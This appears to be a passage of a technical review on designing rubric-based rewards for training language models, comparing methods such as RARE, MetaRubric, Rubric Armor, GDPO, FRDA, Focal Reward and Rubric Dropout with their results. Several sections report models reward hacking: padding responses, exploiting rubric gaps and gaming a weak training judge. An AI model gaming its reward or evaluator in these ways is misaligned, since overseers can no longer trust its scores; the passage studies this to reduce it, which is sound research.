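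Criteria that reward the absence of faults work only for faults that somebody has anticipated. They also reward blank responses, which contain no errors or padding. A blank response scores 0.086 when absence criteria carry 8.6% of the weight, and 0.5 when they carry 50%. Deducting points for faults instead of awarding points for avoiding them doesn't help, because the group advantages stay the same.

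A yes/no criterion also gives the same score to a response with one false claim as to a response with ten. Grading by severity would solve this if the judge can do it consistently.

### Replacing criteria that every response meets

Another approach is to change the rubric while the model trains. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing pairs of responses. The method behind DR Tulu (2025), a model for long research tasks, keeps the original criteria and adds a changing pool of new ones. Both can add criteria for faults that appear only after training has begun.

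Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, compare several ways of doing this. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, with about 5,400 training prompts for three types of video. One training step works as follows:

1. The model writes eight scripts for a prompt, and the training judge grades them.
2. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement if all eight scripts receive full marks on it.
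3. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes up to three new criteria about differences that the remaining criteria don't cover.
4. The judge grades the same eight scripts on the new criteria.
5. The new scores replace the old ones in the reward, and the model trains on the result.

The new criteria keep the weights of the ones they replace and stay in the rubric when the prompt comes up again. In the *Positive* version, a new criterion rewards a desired quality. In the *Negative* version, it gives full marks when an observed flaw is absent and fewer marks for more severe flaws.

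In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the required elements, so the coverage criterion no longer separated them. The criterion that replaced it was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, and it scored zero because this left the supernatural events unexplained.

GPT-5.4 graded the final models on 12 fixed measures, so changes in the training rubrics didn't affect the comparison. The scores are out of 100 and average over the three types of video and four training runs:

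| Training rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.66 |
| Fixed, one per prompt | 71.98 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 70.37 |
| *Positive* replacements | 73.96 |
| Both kinds of replacement | 74.63 |
| *Negative* replacements | 75.80 |

Changing the rubric didn't always help. The adapted DR Tulu method scored lower than the fixed rubrics, though it may do better on the research tasks it was designed for.

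*Negative* replacements improved on fixed rubrics by almost twice as much as *Positive* ones, which fits the argument that ordinary rubrics don't cover faults enough. But the *Negative* criteria also produced a stronger training signal, restoring differences between the eight responses in 78.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for *Positive* ones. These runs don't show whether the model improved because the criteria concerned faults or because they separated the responses better.

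Unlike most work on changing rubrics, this study reports a separate score for each quality. With *Negative* replacements, scores for query fulfilment, narrative coherence, cinematic executability and dramatic effectiveness were higher than with fixed rubrics for every type of video. For 2D animation, query fulfilment was 3.6 points higher, dramatic effectiveness was 3.4 points higher, and the other two were higher by an average of 3.6. The gains were broad, but final scores still ranged from 63.9 for narrative coherence to 99.0 for query fulfilment.

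GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the results, which may have favoured the method. But Claude Sonnet 5 and five doctoral students in computer science also preferred the scripts from the *Negative* version in blind comparisons. The students chose them in 38 of 60 pairs and chose the scripts from fixed rubrics in 13.

### Do the removed criteria still matter?

Tian and colleagues plot the share of original criteria on which all eight scripts have received full marks at least once. The curve rises throughout training and gets steeper later, so a fixed rubric would have lost more and more of its signal. However, the curve can't fall, because a criterion counts as saturated after one perfect group even if the model later starts to fail it.

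That could make replacement risky, because the model is no longer rewarded for meeting a criterion after that criterion is removed from the rubric. To check, Tian and colleagues sampled new scripts and graded them on 1,210 removed criteria. At the midpoint of training, 86.6% of scripts received full marks on all the criteria removed from their rubric, and at the end 90.4% did. Some drop from the original 100% is expected, because the method removes criteria just after a perfect result, which may have been partly luck. The rise between the two checks suggests the model wasn't forgetting the old requirements.

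Still, in a third of the groups at the end, at least one of the eight scripts fell short on a removed criterion, so those criteria could have provided some training signal again. A natural addition to the method would be to restore a criterion when the model begins to fail it.

### Two tests of what a changed rubric contributes

By the end of a run, a model trained with a changing rubric differs in many small ways from one trained with a fixed rubric, so Tian and colleagues also ran a paired-branch test. At the first revision of a rubric, they copied the model and trained both copies for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with the new, using the same data order and random state for both.

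The copies with the new rubric were ahead by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after 20, averaged over the three types of video. Because only the rubric differed, this is more direct evidence of its effect than comparing whole runs. But the test used a different version of the method, in which all prompts for a type of video share one rubric and revisions happen only periodically. The test also doesn't show how much the *Negative* replacements contributed, and with only one pair of copies per type of video, the difference could be due to chance.

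The method in *MetaRubric* rewrites unclear criteria and changes their weights between stages of training. To test whether the final rubric is enough by itself, the paper also trains a new Qwen3-4B with that rubric from the start. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, the untrained model scored 8.83, the model trained with only the final rubric scored 9.04, and the model trained with the changing rubric scored 13.02. On a test with dental X-rays, the corresponding scores were 20.59, 21.78 and 26.35. Training with only the final rubric produced just 5% of the changing rubric's gain on the first test and 21% on the second.

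The paper concludes that the order of the rubrics matters, because criteria that work late in training may not suit an early stage. The retrained model also scored lower than a model that was trained with the original, fixed rubric and reached 10.56 on HealthBench-Hard and 23.18 on the X-ray test. This difference is consistent with the conclusion, but each result comes from a single training run, and the full method differs from ordinary training in more than its rubric.

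### Putting the missing qualities into the reward

One of those differences is that *MetaRubric* adds relevance, coherence and concision to every reward. If $S$ is the rubric score, $U$ a rating of how well the evidence supports the response's claims, and $Q$ the lowest of the ratings for relevance, coherence and concision, all from 0 to 1, the rubric part of the reward is

$$R=\min(S,U)\,\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

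Suppose a padded response scores 0.9 on the rubric and 0.2 on concision, while a focused one scores 0.7 on the rubric and at least 0.9 on all three qualities. If the claims in both are well supported, the padded response gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the focused one gets at least 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67. The rubric score alone would have ranked the padded response higher.

The method also requires evidence for each criterion. In a test of whether this was needed, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses, removing from each the content that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still marked 82.0% of these criteria as met, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 69.8%. *MetaRubric* therefore has the judge give three ratings, for whether the response fulfils the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest.

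The reward targets the losses that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but the published results don't show whether it prevents them. The paper reports accuracy gains on HealthBench-Hard but doesn't report communication quality. Its ablation study, which removes parts of the method one at a time, keeps the factor for relevance, coherence and concision in every version, so the factor's effect on conciseness remains unknown.

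### When a new rubric inherits the old one's faults

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* trains one model to write both responses and the rubrics for them. The paper first examines a simpler system that alternates between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. Through step 800, all responses received the same reward in 27% to 32% of the system's response groups. That share rose to 44% by step 1,000, so new rubrics alone didn't keep the responses distinguishable.

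The paper's own method finds groups in which the responses differ but the rewards don't. It stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, then rewards the model for writing a rubric that separates them more clearly in the same order and penalizes it for reversing the order. If the old rubric scored the more complete response higher because it didn't account for padding, the model is still rewarded for keeping that order in the new one. The sharper training signal can improve benchmark scores without correcting what the rubric rewards.

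### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* tries to find a rubric's gaps before a model can exploit them. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious flaw. A second judge confirms the flaw, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The method accepts the revision only if the flawed response now scores lower and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

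In one of the paper's examples, the model has to name the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that also places France's capital in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks that claim.

To test the rubrics, Yang and colleagues used pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, directly generated rubrics ranked 70.11% of pairs correctly, and repaired rubrics ranked 77.09% correctly. The number of criteria barely changed, from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on one benchmark, so the improvement didn't come from making rubrics longer. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing a flawed response, accuracy was 71.69%, so most of the improvement depended on having an actual example to repair the rubric against.

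Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did better. Qwen2.5-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.64 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 30.24 when trained on the directly generated rubrics. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, it scored 56.60 with the repaired rubrics and 54.11 with the directly generated ones. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

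This result is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on length or formatting, but a single win rate can't show whether accuracy, completeness and relevance all improved. The repairs also cover only flaws that the attacking model found and the second judge rated as serious. A model in training may find other flaws, particularly since it can also exploit the training judge's errors.

### Adding a general preference score

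Xia and colleagues use a preference model, which predicts which of two answers a person would like better, instead of writing the missing criteria. The model learned from whole answers, so its score may reflect qualities that a particular rubric leaves out. Adding this score directly to the rubric score would reward some qualities twice, because people also like accurate and complete answers.

Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC) uses whitening to subtract the part of the preference score that the rubric's dimensions predict, then adds what remains as another dimension. If two answers differ in preference score only because one is more complete, and the rubric already covers completeness, they should score nearly the same on the new dimension.

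Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the chat prompts with five different rewards. These are the average Arena-Hard scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Rubric total | 67.41 |
| Preference score alone | 77.08 |
| Rubric total plus preference score | 78.12 |
| Preference score as another dimension, without whitening | 78.13 |
| RSDC | 79.58 |

Most of the improvement over the rubric total came from the preference model, which beat the rubric by almost 10 points on its own. Subtracting the overlap improved on the simpler combinations by about 1.5 points, a difference small enough that repeated training runs might not reproduce it. Arena-Hard also suits a preference model, since both reward the answer a reader would choose in a comparison.

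The result shows that the rubric omitted much of what Arena-Hard measures. It doesn't show that RSDC made the gains more balanced, because Xia and colleagues give no scores for separate dimensions under RSDC. The part of the preference score that the rubric can't predict may include readability or relevance, but it also includes the preference model's errors. If that model scores long answers higher and the rubric has no criteria on length, whitening leaves that bias in the reward.

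## Does combining the scores differently keep the gains balanced?

Researchers can keep the same rubric and judge and change only how they turn the verdicts into a training signal. Most such methods target one suspected cause of one-sided gains, such as unequal weights, unequal spread or saturated criteria, so their experiments also test whether that cause is real. If a paper reports only benchmark scores, the test is indirect, because those scores can rise without the gains becoming more even.

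### Putting every reward on the same scale

A dimension whose scores vary widely between responses can dominate the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, remove this advantage by normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards up:

$$A_i=\sum_d w_d\,\frac{r_{i,d}-\text{mean}(r_{1,d},\dots,r_{G,d})}{\text{std}(r_{1,d},\dots,r_{G,d})}$$

Here $r_{i,d}$ is response $i$'s score on reward $d$, and $w_d$ is that reward's weight. A second normalisation, over the whole batch of prompts, keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

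GDPO also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. In a group of two responses scored on two yes/no rewards, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it is ahead on one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much when it is ahead on both. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO can also separate responses with equal totals, but it doesn't do so in their example when the rewards have equal weights. Each of the three responses earns exactly one of the two rewards, so the normalised scores cancel and every advantage is still zero.

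Their experiments don't use rubrics. Programs compute the rewards, and the paper reports each one separately, which makes any trade between them visible. These are the results for two tool-calling models and for two reasoning models on AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct tool calls | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
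| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct tool calls | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct AIME answers | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct AIME answers | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both rewards in every case. The tool-calling results are averages over five training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation for them than for most results in this literature. On AIME, though, both methods made responses shorter but less accurate, and GDPO only reduced the loss in accuracy. Putting rewards on equal scales also doesn't stop a model from learning the easier one first. In training curves for the 1.5B reasoning model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both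 methods, while correctness fell.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation was worse. The 1.5B tool-calling model still made 29.3% of its calls correctly, but none of its responses had the right format. A possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. GRPO's division enlarges small differences, which helps a reward with a narrow range when the responses differ only on that reward.

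Changing the weights did little to protect accuracy. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With that rule and GDPO, the 7B model answered 57.7% of AIME problems correctly, more than before training, although 12.3% of its responses were now too long. A rubric could use the same rule by counting conciseness only when a response meets the accuracy criteria.

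### Equal influence for each dimension of a rubric

Xia and colleagues adapt GDPO to rubrics in a method called Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA). It normalises each dimension that the prompt's rubric covers, takes a plain average, and normalises the result again within the group:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{d\in S}\frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

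$S$ is the set of covered dimensions, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on dimension $d$. The author's weights still affect the score within a dimension, but no longer between dimensions.

The earlier group of four responses shows the effect. Completeness had 80% of the weight and conciseness 20%, and training reinforced the most complete but least concise response. The last three columns give the group advantages under the ordinary total, a plain average of the two raw scores, and FRDA:

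| Response | Completeness | Conciseness | FRDA before second normalisation | Ordinary total | Plain average | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.39 | −1.53 | −1.00 | −1.35 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.24 | −0.22 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.32 | +0.65 | +1.00 | +1.09 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.16 | +1.09 | −1.00 | −0.57 |

Response 3 scores highest under FRDA. If a response with an advantage of 1 again becomes 10% more likely, expected completeness rises from 0.500 to 0.507 and expected conciseness from 0.650 to 0.658. The ordinary total raised completeness to 0.522 but lowered conciseness to 0.631. In this group, FRDA avoids the loss in conciseness but improves completeness less.

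The plain average favours conciseness too much. Conciseness scores in this group are more spread out than completeness scores, so they determine the entire training signal, and expected completeness doesn't change. If the scores are normalised but the 80/20 weights are kept, response 4 again gets the highest combined score and conciseness falls. Balancing the gains in this group requires both equal scales and a larger weight for conciseness.

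FRDA always gives each dimension half of the signal when there are two, but with three or more, correlations can still push one dimension's score down. If conciseness has a correlation of −0.6 with both accuracy and completeness, and those two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, conciseness's share of the signal is about −13%. FRDA therefore makes a steady decline in one dimension less likely but can't rule it out.

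Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with FRDA, with the ordinary total and with Rubric Dropout, which hides a random part of the rubric at each step. These are the average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary total | Rubric Dropout (50%) | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 69.54 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 81.41 | 83.16 |
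| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 44.95 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.33 | 55.68 |

FRDA scored highest on all four benchmarks. Its lead over Rubric Dropout was clear in chat and science, where the weights were uneven, and almost zero in medicine, where they were more even. This pattern would fit uneven weights causing part of the problem, but three subjects are too few to establish that.

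FRDA's rubric reward (the weighted total) stayed close to that of ordinary training at nearly every step in all three subjects. So FRDA didn't work by slowing training down, and the total didn't show that one model was better than the other.

For chat, Xia and colleagues also checked the balance directly. The whitened scores of all five dimensions changed less under FRDA, whether they had been rising or falling. Whitened scores are hard to interpret. The scores on the conciseness criteria are better evidence, and they stayed higher under FRDA late in training. Responses were also shorter, averaging 4,496 at step 600 compared with 5,180 under the ordinary total. But between steps 400 and 600, average length grew by 37% under FRDA and 38% under the ordinary total, so FRDA seems to have kept responses shorter without stopping their growth. The paper doesn't report this breakdown for science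 or medicine.

An ablation tested the plain average of raw dimension scores. Its best Arena-Hard score was 70.82, almost the same as with the ordinary total, but its mean score late in training was only 64.76. Xia and colleagues attribute this to dimensions with widely spread scores, as in the four-response example, but don't report the spreads. No experiment normalised the dimensions while keeping the author's weights, so it's unclear how much of FRDA's gain came from treating the dimensions equally.

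### Moving weight towards headroom

Focal Reward, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, addresses saturation. Fixed weights don't change when the model masters a criterion, so this method recalculates them for every group of responses:

1. The judge compares the responses in pairs and scores them on each criterion from 0 to 10. The fixed weights turn these scores into a provisional reward for each response.
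2. The method estimates how saturated each criterion is by averaging its scores over the group. Responses with a high provisional reward count more, and the best response can count up to 16 times as much as the worst.
3. It shrinks the weights of saturated criteria, then rescales all weights so that their sum stays the same.
4. The same scores, combined with the new weights, produce the final reward.

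If $P_k$ is the estimated saturation of criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, the new weight is

$$w'_k\propto w_k\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small, and $\gamma$ was 2 in the main experiments. For two criteria with equal original weights and saturations of 0.9 and 0.5, the new weights are in the ratio 1 to 25. The method can also raise a criterion's weight again if the requirement is neglected. If saturation falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the factor that multiplies the criterion's weight grows ninefold. The reweighting needs no extra calls to the judge.

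Focal Reward helped most on hard criteria, those on which the untrained model scored below 5. With Qwen2.5-7B and general prompts, 47.4% of responses passed these criteria after training with Focal Reward, compared with 39.2% with fixed weights. Across six pairs of runs, the pass rate on hard criteria improved by 5.1 to 10.4 points, while the pass rate on easy criteria never changed by more than 0.8 points.

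This is direct evidence of more even gains, but only between hard and easy criteria. Huang and colleagues don't report separate results for qualities such as accuracy and conciseness, so one might have improved more than the other.

The benchmark averages also rose. The table includes two stricter rules, which the next subsection explains, and averages each model's results over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
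|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
| Minimum | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
| Fixed equal weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
| Fixed weights from GPT-4o | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.68 | 60.02 | 67.91 |
| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.25 | 59.96 | 68.86 |

The better Focal Reward version beat the better fixed weighting in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The lead was sometimes tiny, such as 60.47 to 60.23 on Arena-Hard with Qwen3-8B.

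An ablation suggests that weights need to change during training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.62 on the four general benchmarks with Focal Reward. With the new weights calculated once and then frozen, it averaged 46.04, about the same as with fixed equal weights (46.15). It averaged 46.70 when every response counted equally in the estimate of saturation.

A low score on a criterion may come from bad wording or from a judge that wrongly rejects good responses, rather than from something the model has yet to learn. Focal Reward would then increase the weight of a faulty measurement. If a few responses happen to satisfy the judge, training will reinforce whatever they did.

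### Why the minimum and the veto did worse

Rewarding only the lowest criterion score seems like the most direct way to prevent one-sided gains, because strength on one criterion can't compensate for weakness on another. It works well in the four-response example, where the minimums over the two dimensions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so response 3 gets the highest reward.

But in tests by Huang and colleagues, training on the minimum score gave results 3 to 5 points lower on average than the better fixed weighting. So did training with a veto, which withholds reward from responses that break a hard rule. The veto lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 63.36 before training to 57.49 after.

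The likely reason is that both rules discard information. Suppose a rubric has ten yes/no criteria and each response has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one. Only 11% of responses meet all ten, so in 40% of groups of eight, every response has a minimum of 0 and the group provides no training signal. Scores from 0 to 10 produce fewer ties, but a response that improves on nine criteria gets no credit if its lowest score stays the same. The minimum is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because the lowest of many scores is often one the judge set too low.

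A veto has a similar weakness. If every response breaks the rule, none earns a reward, and if no response breaks it, the veto has no effect. The conditional length reward in *GDPO* was also a gate, but it helped. There, the model already answered many problems correctly, and a wrong answer lost only the length reward.

For the minimum and veto rules, Huang and colleagues report only benchmark scores. Either rule may have made results more even but lower overall.

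### POW3R and its conflicting results

Headroom alone doesn't guarantee a training signal, so POW3R, by Tyagi and colleagues, raises the weights of criteria on which the current responses differ.

With its default settings, POW3R multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, so a 3-point criterion can count for about 2 to 4.5 points. Criteria on which the responses score differently already have more influence on an ordinary total, and POW3R increases that influence. It preserves the balance between categories to keep one group of criteria from dominating.

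Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with ordinary rubric training for three models on two datasets, one of which included images. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. One of the measures was strict completion, the share of prompts for which the response meets every required criterion. It partly measures balance, because doing well on other criteria can't make up for a missed requirement, but it doesn't show which qualities improved.

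Two later papers tested POW3R against ordinary training and got opposite results:

| | Yang and colleagues | Yazdani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Training judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.5 |
| Test | HealthBench-Hard, graded by a reference judge | Average over four rubric datasets |
| Ordinary total | 28.2 | 73.8 |
| POW3R | 27.0 | 74.7 |

Yang and colleagues tested an incomplete version of the method. Their rubrics had no category labels, so the part that balances categories was inactive. They also recalculated the weights from each group alone, while the original method smooths them over successive visits to the same prompt. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether the full method keeps categories balanced.

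The training judges may matter more than how the scores are combined. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates training pressure on the criteria that the model is learning to game. Late in training, the training judge accepted but the reference judge rejected 42.2% of all criteria with POW3R, compared with 40.4% with the ordinary total.

Differences in judge strength could explain why the results disagree. Faster learning could lead to over-optimisation sooner when the judge is weak, while more of the rapid improvement would be real with a strong judge such as GPT-5.5. However, neither comparison varies the judge while keeping everything else the same.

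Chance could also explain the conflict. The differences are 1.2 and 0.9 points, each from single training runs, but two runs of the same method in the dropout paper differed by about 3 points.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues abandon the weighted total and borrow a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats exam questions as evidence about a student's ability, and recognises that some questions are harder or more informative than others. Their reward treats criteria the same way. The probability that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

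$$\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of a response's verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality follows a bell curve centred on zero.

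Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth the same number of points, with difficulties of 0 and 2 and both with a discrimination of 1. An average response meets the easier one half the time and the harder one about 2% of the time. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, a response that meets only the easier criterion earns about 0.43 and one that meets only the harder criterion earns about 0.61, whereas an ordinary total would give them the same reward.

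With Qwen3.5-4B, the share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher with this method than with ordinary training, averaged over four datasets. Yazdani and colleagues also split the medical and science criteria into eight difficulty bands. The method was ahead by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of them, including all the bands from medium to very hard. As with Focal Reward, these results show more progress on difficult criteria but don't show how separate qualities changed. The overall difference depended on the model, and was −0.2 points with Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 with Llama-3.1-8B.

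The method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one shared quality, so a better response is more likely to meet each one. A conciseness criterion breaks this assumption if the most complete responses tend to fail it. The network would then probably assign it a low discrimination, and the criterion would have little effect on the reward. That could make a one-sided trade worse, although responses in these runs were shorter, which suggests that padding, at least, didn't increase. Yazdani and colleagues mention using several quality scores as a possible extension for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

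### Training on one dimension at a time

Lan bases the reward in each training stage on a single dimension, such as accuracy or completeness, and switches to another in the next stage, so the dimensions are never added together. In the four-response example, a completeness stage would reinforce response 4 most, while a conciseness stage would reinforce response 2 most. Balance then depends on whether later stages reverse the losses that earlier stages caused in other dimensions.

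Average scores on held-out HealthBench prompts rose for all four Qwen3 models, from 0.556 to 0.576 for the 1.7B model and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the 14B model. Each training step also took 47% to 59% less time.

Lan repeated the comparison with smaller training judges, so their scores can be checked against those of a larger judge. When Qwen3-4B supplied the reward, it scored the model from ordinary training at 0.85, while Qwen3-32B scored it at 0.63. They scored the model from alternating training at 0.84 and 0.66, respectively. The gap between the judges was slightly smaller with alternating training than with ordinary training, and the same was true for the two other small judges, so alternating may reduce gaming a little.

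These scores are all totals, so they don't show whether any dimension fell. Lan also found that the order of the dimensions affects stability and final performance, and proposed a search for a good order.

### Giving each passage its own credit

In the warfarin example, GRPO reinforced the best response's padding as much as its warning about bleeding. CoCA, by Zhu and colleagues, is meant to distinguish between them.

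It first works out how much each criterion contributed to the response's advantage:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{s_j\,(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)}{\sum_{s_l>0}s_l}$$

Here $s_j$ is the points for criterion $j$, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets it, and $\bar z_j$ is the share of responses in the group that meet it. For the padded warfarin response, the bleeding criterion contributes +0.25, the two alternative-remedy criteria contribute +0.19 together, and the padding criterion contributes −0.19. The sum is +0.25 because this version doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

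CoCA then looks for the tokens that each criterion concerns. It adds the criterion to the prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change at each position in the response. Positions with larger changes receive more of that criterion's credit. If CoCA locates the padding well enough, the padding's tokens can receive a negative advantage while the warning's tokens receive a positive one. To limit computation, CoCA does this only for the few criteria that contributed most.

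Zhu and colleagues report that CoCA improved on ordinary rubric training by an average of 4.2% across seven medical and science benchmarks. They also compared verdicts before and after training, and found that models trained with CoCA met more of the criteria they had previously failed and continued to meet more of those they had previously passed. Fewer regressions suggest more balanced improvement, but the comparison pools all criteria, so losses could still be concentrated in one dimension.

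CoCA's credits always add up to the ordinary advantage, so it doesn't give a neglected dimension more influence over which response scores higher. It can only help the model learn the good parts of a response without the bad ones.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout targets a different problem, which is that a model can find a shortcut for a criterion and collect the same reward at every step. Yang and colleagues remove a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, and draw a new selection at each step. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

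$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

All responses to a prompt are scored on the same selected criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. At least three criteria are always kept, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

Hiding criteria doesn't change their relative influence on average, but it adds more noise to some responses than to others. Suppose two responses are each 6 points ahead of their group, one from a single criterion and the other from six criteria worth 1 point each. With half of the criteria hidden, both lead by 3 points on average. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 6, while the second's is between 2 and 4 in 78% of cases. The extra noise may slow learning that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

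These are the reference judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and subject | Ordinary total | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

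The largest gain was 7 points, for the 8B model in science. The 1.7B model gained nothing in medicine with half of the rubric hidden, and hiding 60% made the 8B model slightly worse than ordinary training. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly helped by reducing the decline afterwards. The 8B model kept its advantage when training continued for two full passes over the data.

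Yang and colleagues break the final scores down by type of criterion, which few of these papers do. In the 8B medical run with half of the rubric hidden, the pass rate on context awareness was 44.0%, compared with 31.3% after ordinary training. The pass rate on all clinical criteria together was also higher (54.1% versus 50.2%), but the rate on communication criteria was nearly the same (35.9% versus 35.4%). Dropout thus improved the results unevenly. With the 4B model and 30% of the rubric hidden, context awareness was 7.3 points lower than after ordinary training, and communication was 3.3 points higher.

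Rubric Dropout may lower the share of criteria a model meets. Yazdani and colleagues did something similar to save money, training Qwen3.5-4B on a random half of each rubric, and the share of criteria met was 2.3 points lower than with the full rubric. However, their judge was much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and they tested on the same kinds of rubric as in training, so dropping criteria may have prevented less gaming and removed more useful signal.

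Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut while another is hidden. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden independently, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, so all three are hidden together 50% of the time.

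With half of the rubric hidden, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model and subject that Yang and colleagues compare. The largest difference, for the 4B model in medicine, comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower, so its average lead across both pairs is about 0.9 points. The published comparison covers overall scores and wrongly credited criteria, so it doesn't show whether hiding whole groups made the gains more even.

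### When equal treatment is the wrong aim

FRDA gives communication style as much influence as factual reliability whenever a rubric covers both. That may suit a request for travel ideas, but in a medical answer a false claim about a drug matters more than an awkward sentence. If the rubric's writer deliberately gave accuracy most of the weight, FRDA overrides that decision.

Equal treatment can also give a single criterion too much influence. In the HealthBench rubric on cardiac arrest guidelines, nine criteria concern accuracy and one concerns completeness. FRDA would give the completeness criterion as much influence as the other nine together, which would also amplify any mistakes the judge makes on it. If seven of eight responses meet that criterion, the one that fails gets a normalised score of −2.65, and a single wrong verdict can cause this.

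Grouping the criteria then amounts to choosing weights. In a rubric with two dimensions, accuracy and conciseness, splitting accuracy into "correct facts" and "appropriate caution" would raise its nominal share from one half to two thirds without changing any criterion or weight.

For some qualities, keeping a minimum standard matters more than getting an equal share of the gains. A model that already meets 98% of safety criteria has little room to improve on them, but a fall to 90% could be serious. Headroom weighting would give these criteria less weight until such a fall began, so it may be sensible to set a fixed minimum weight for them.

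GDPO applies its weights after normalisation, so an author could prioritise some dimensions, such as by giving accuracy twice the weight of conciseness, without the result depending on which scores are more spread out. The weights still have to allow for conflicts between dimensions. In the four-response example, the expected conciseness score falls unless conciseness gets at least about 45% of the weight.
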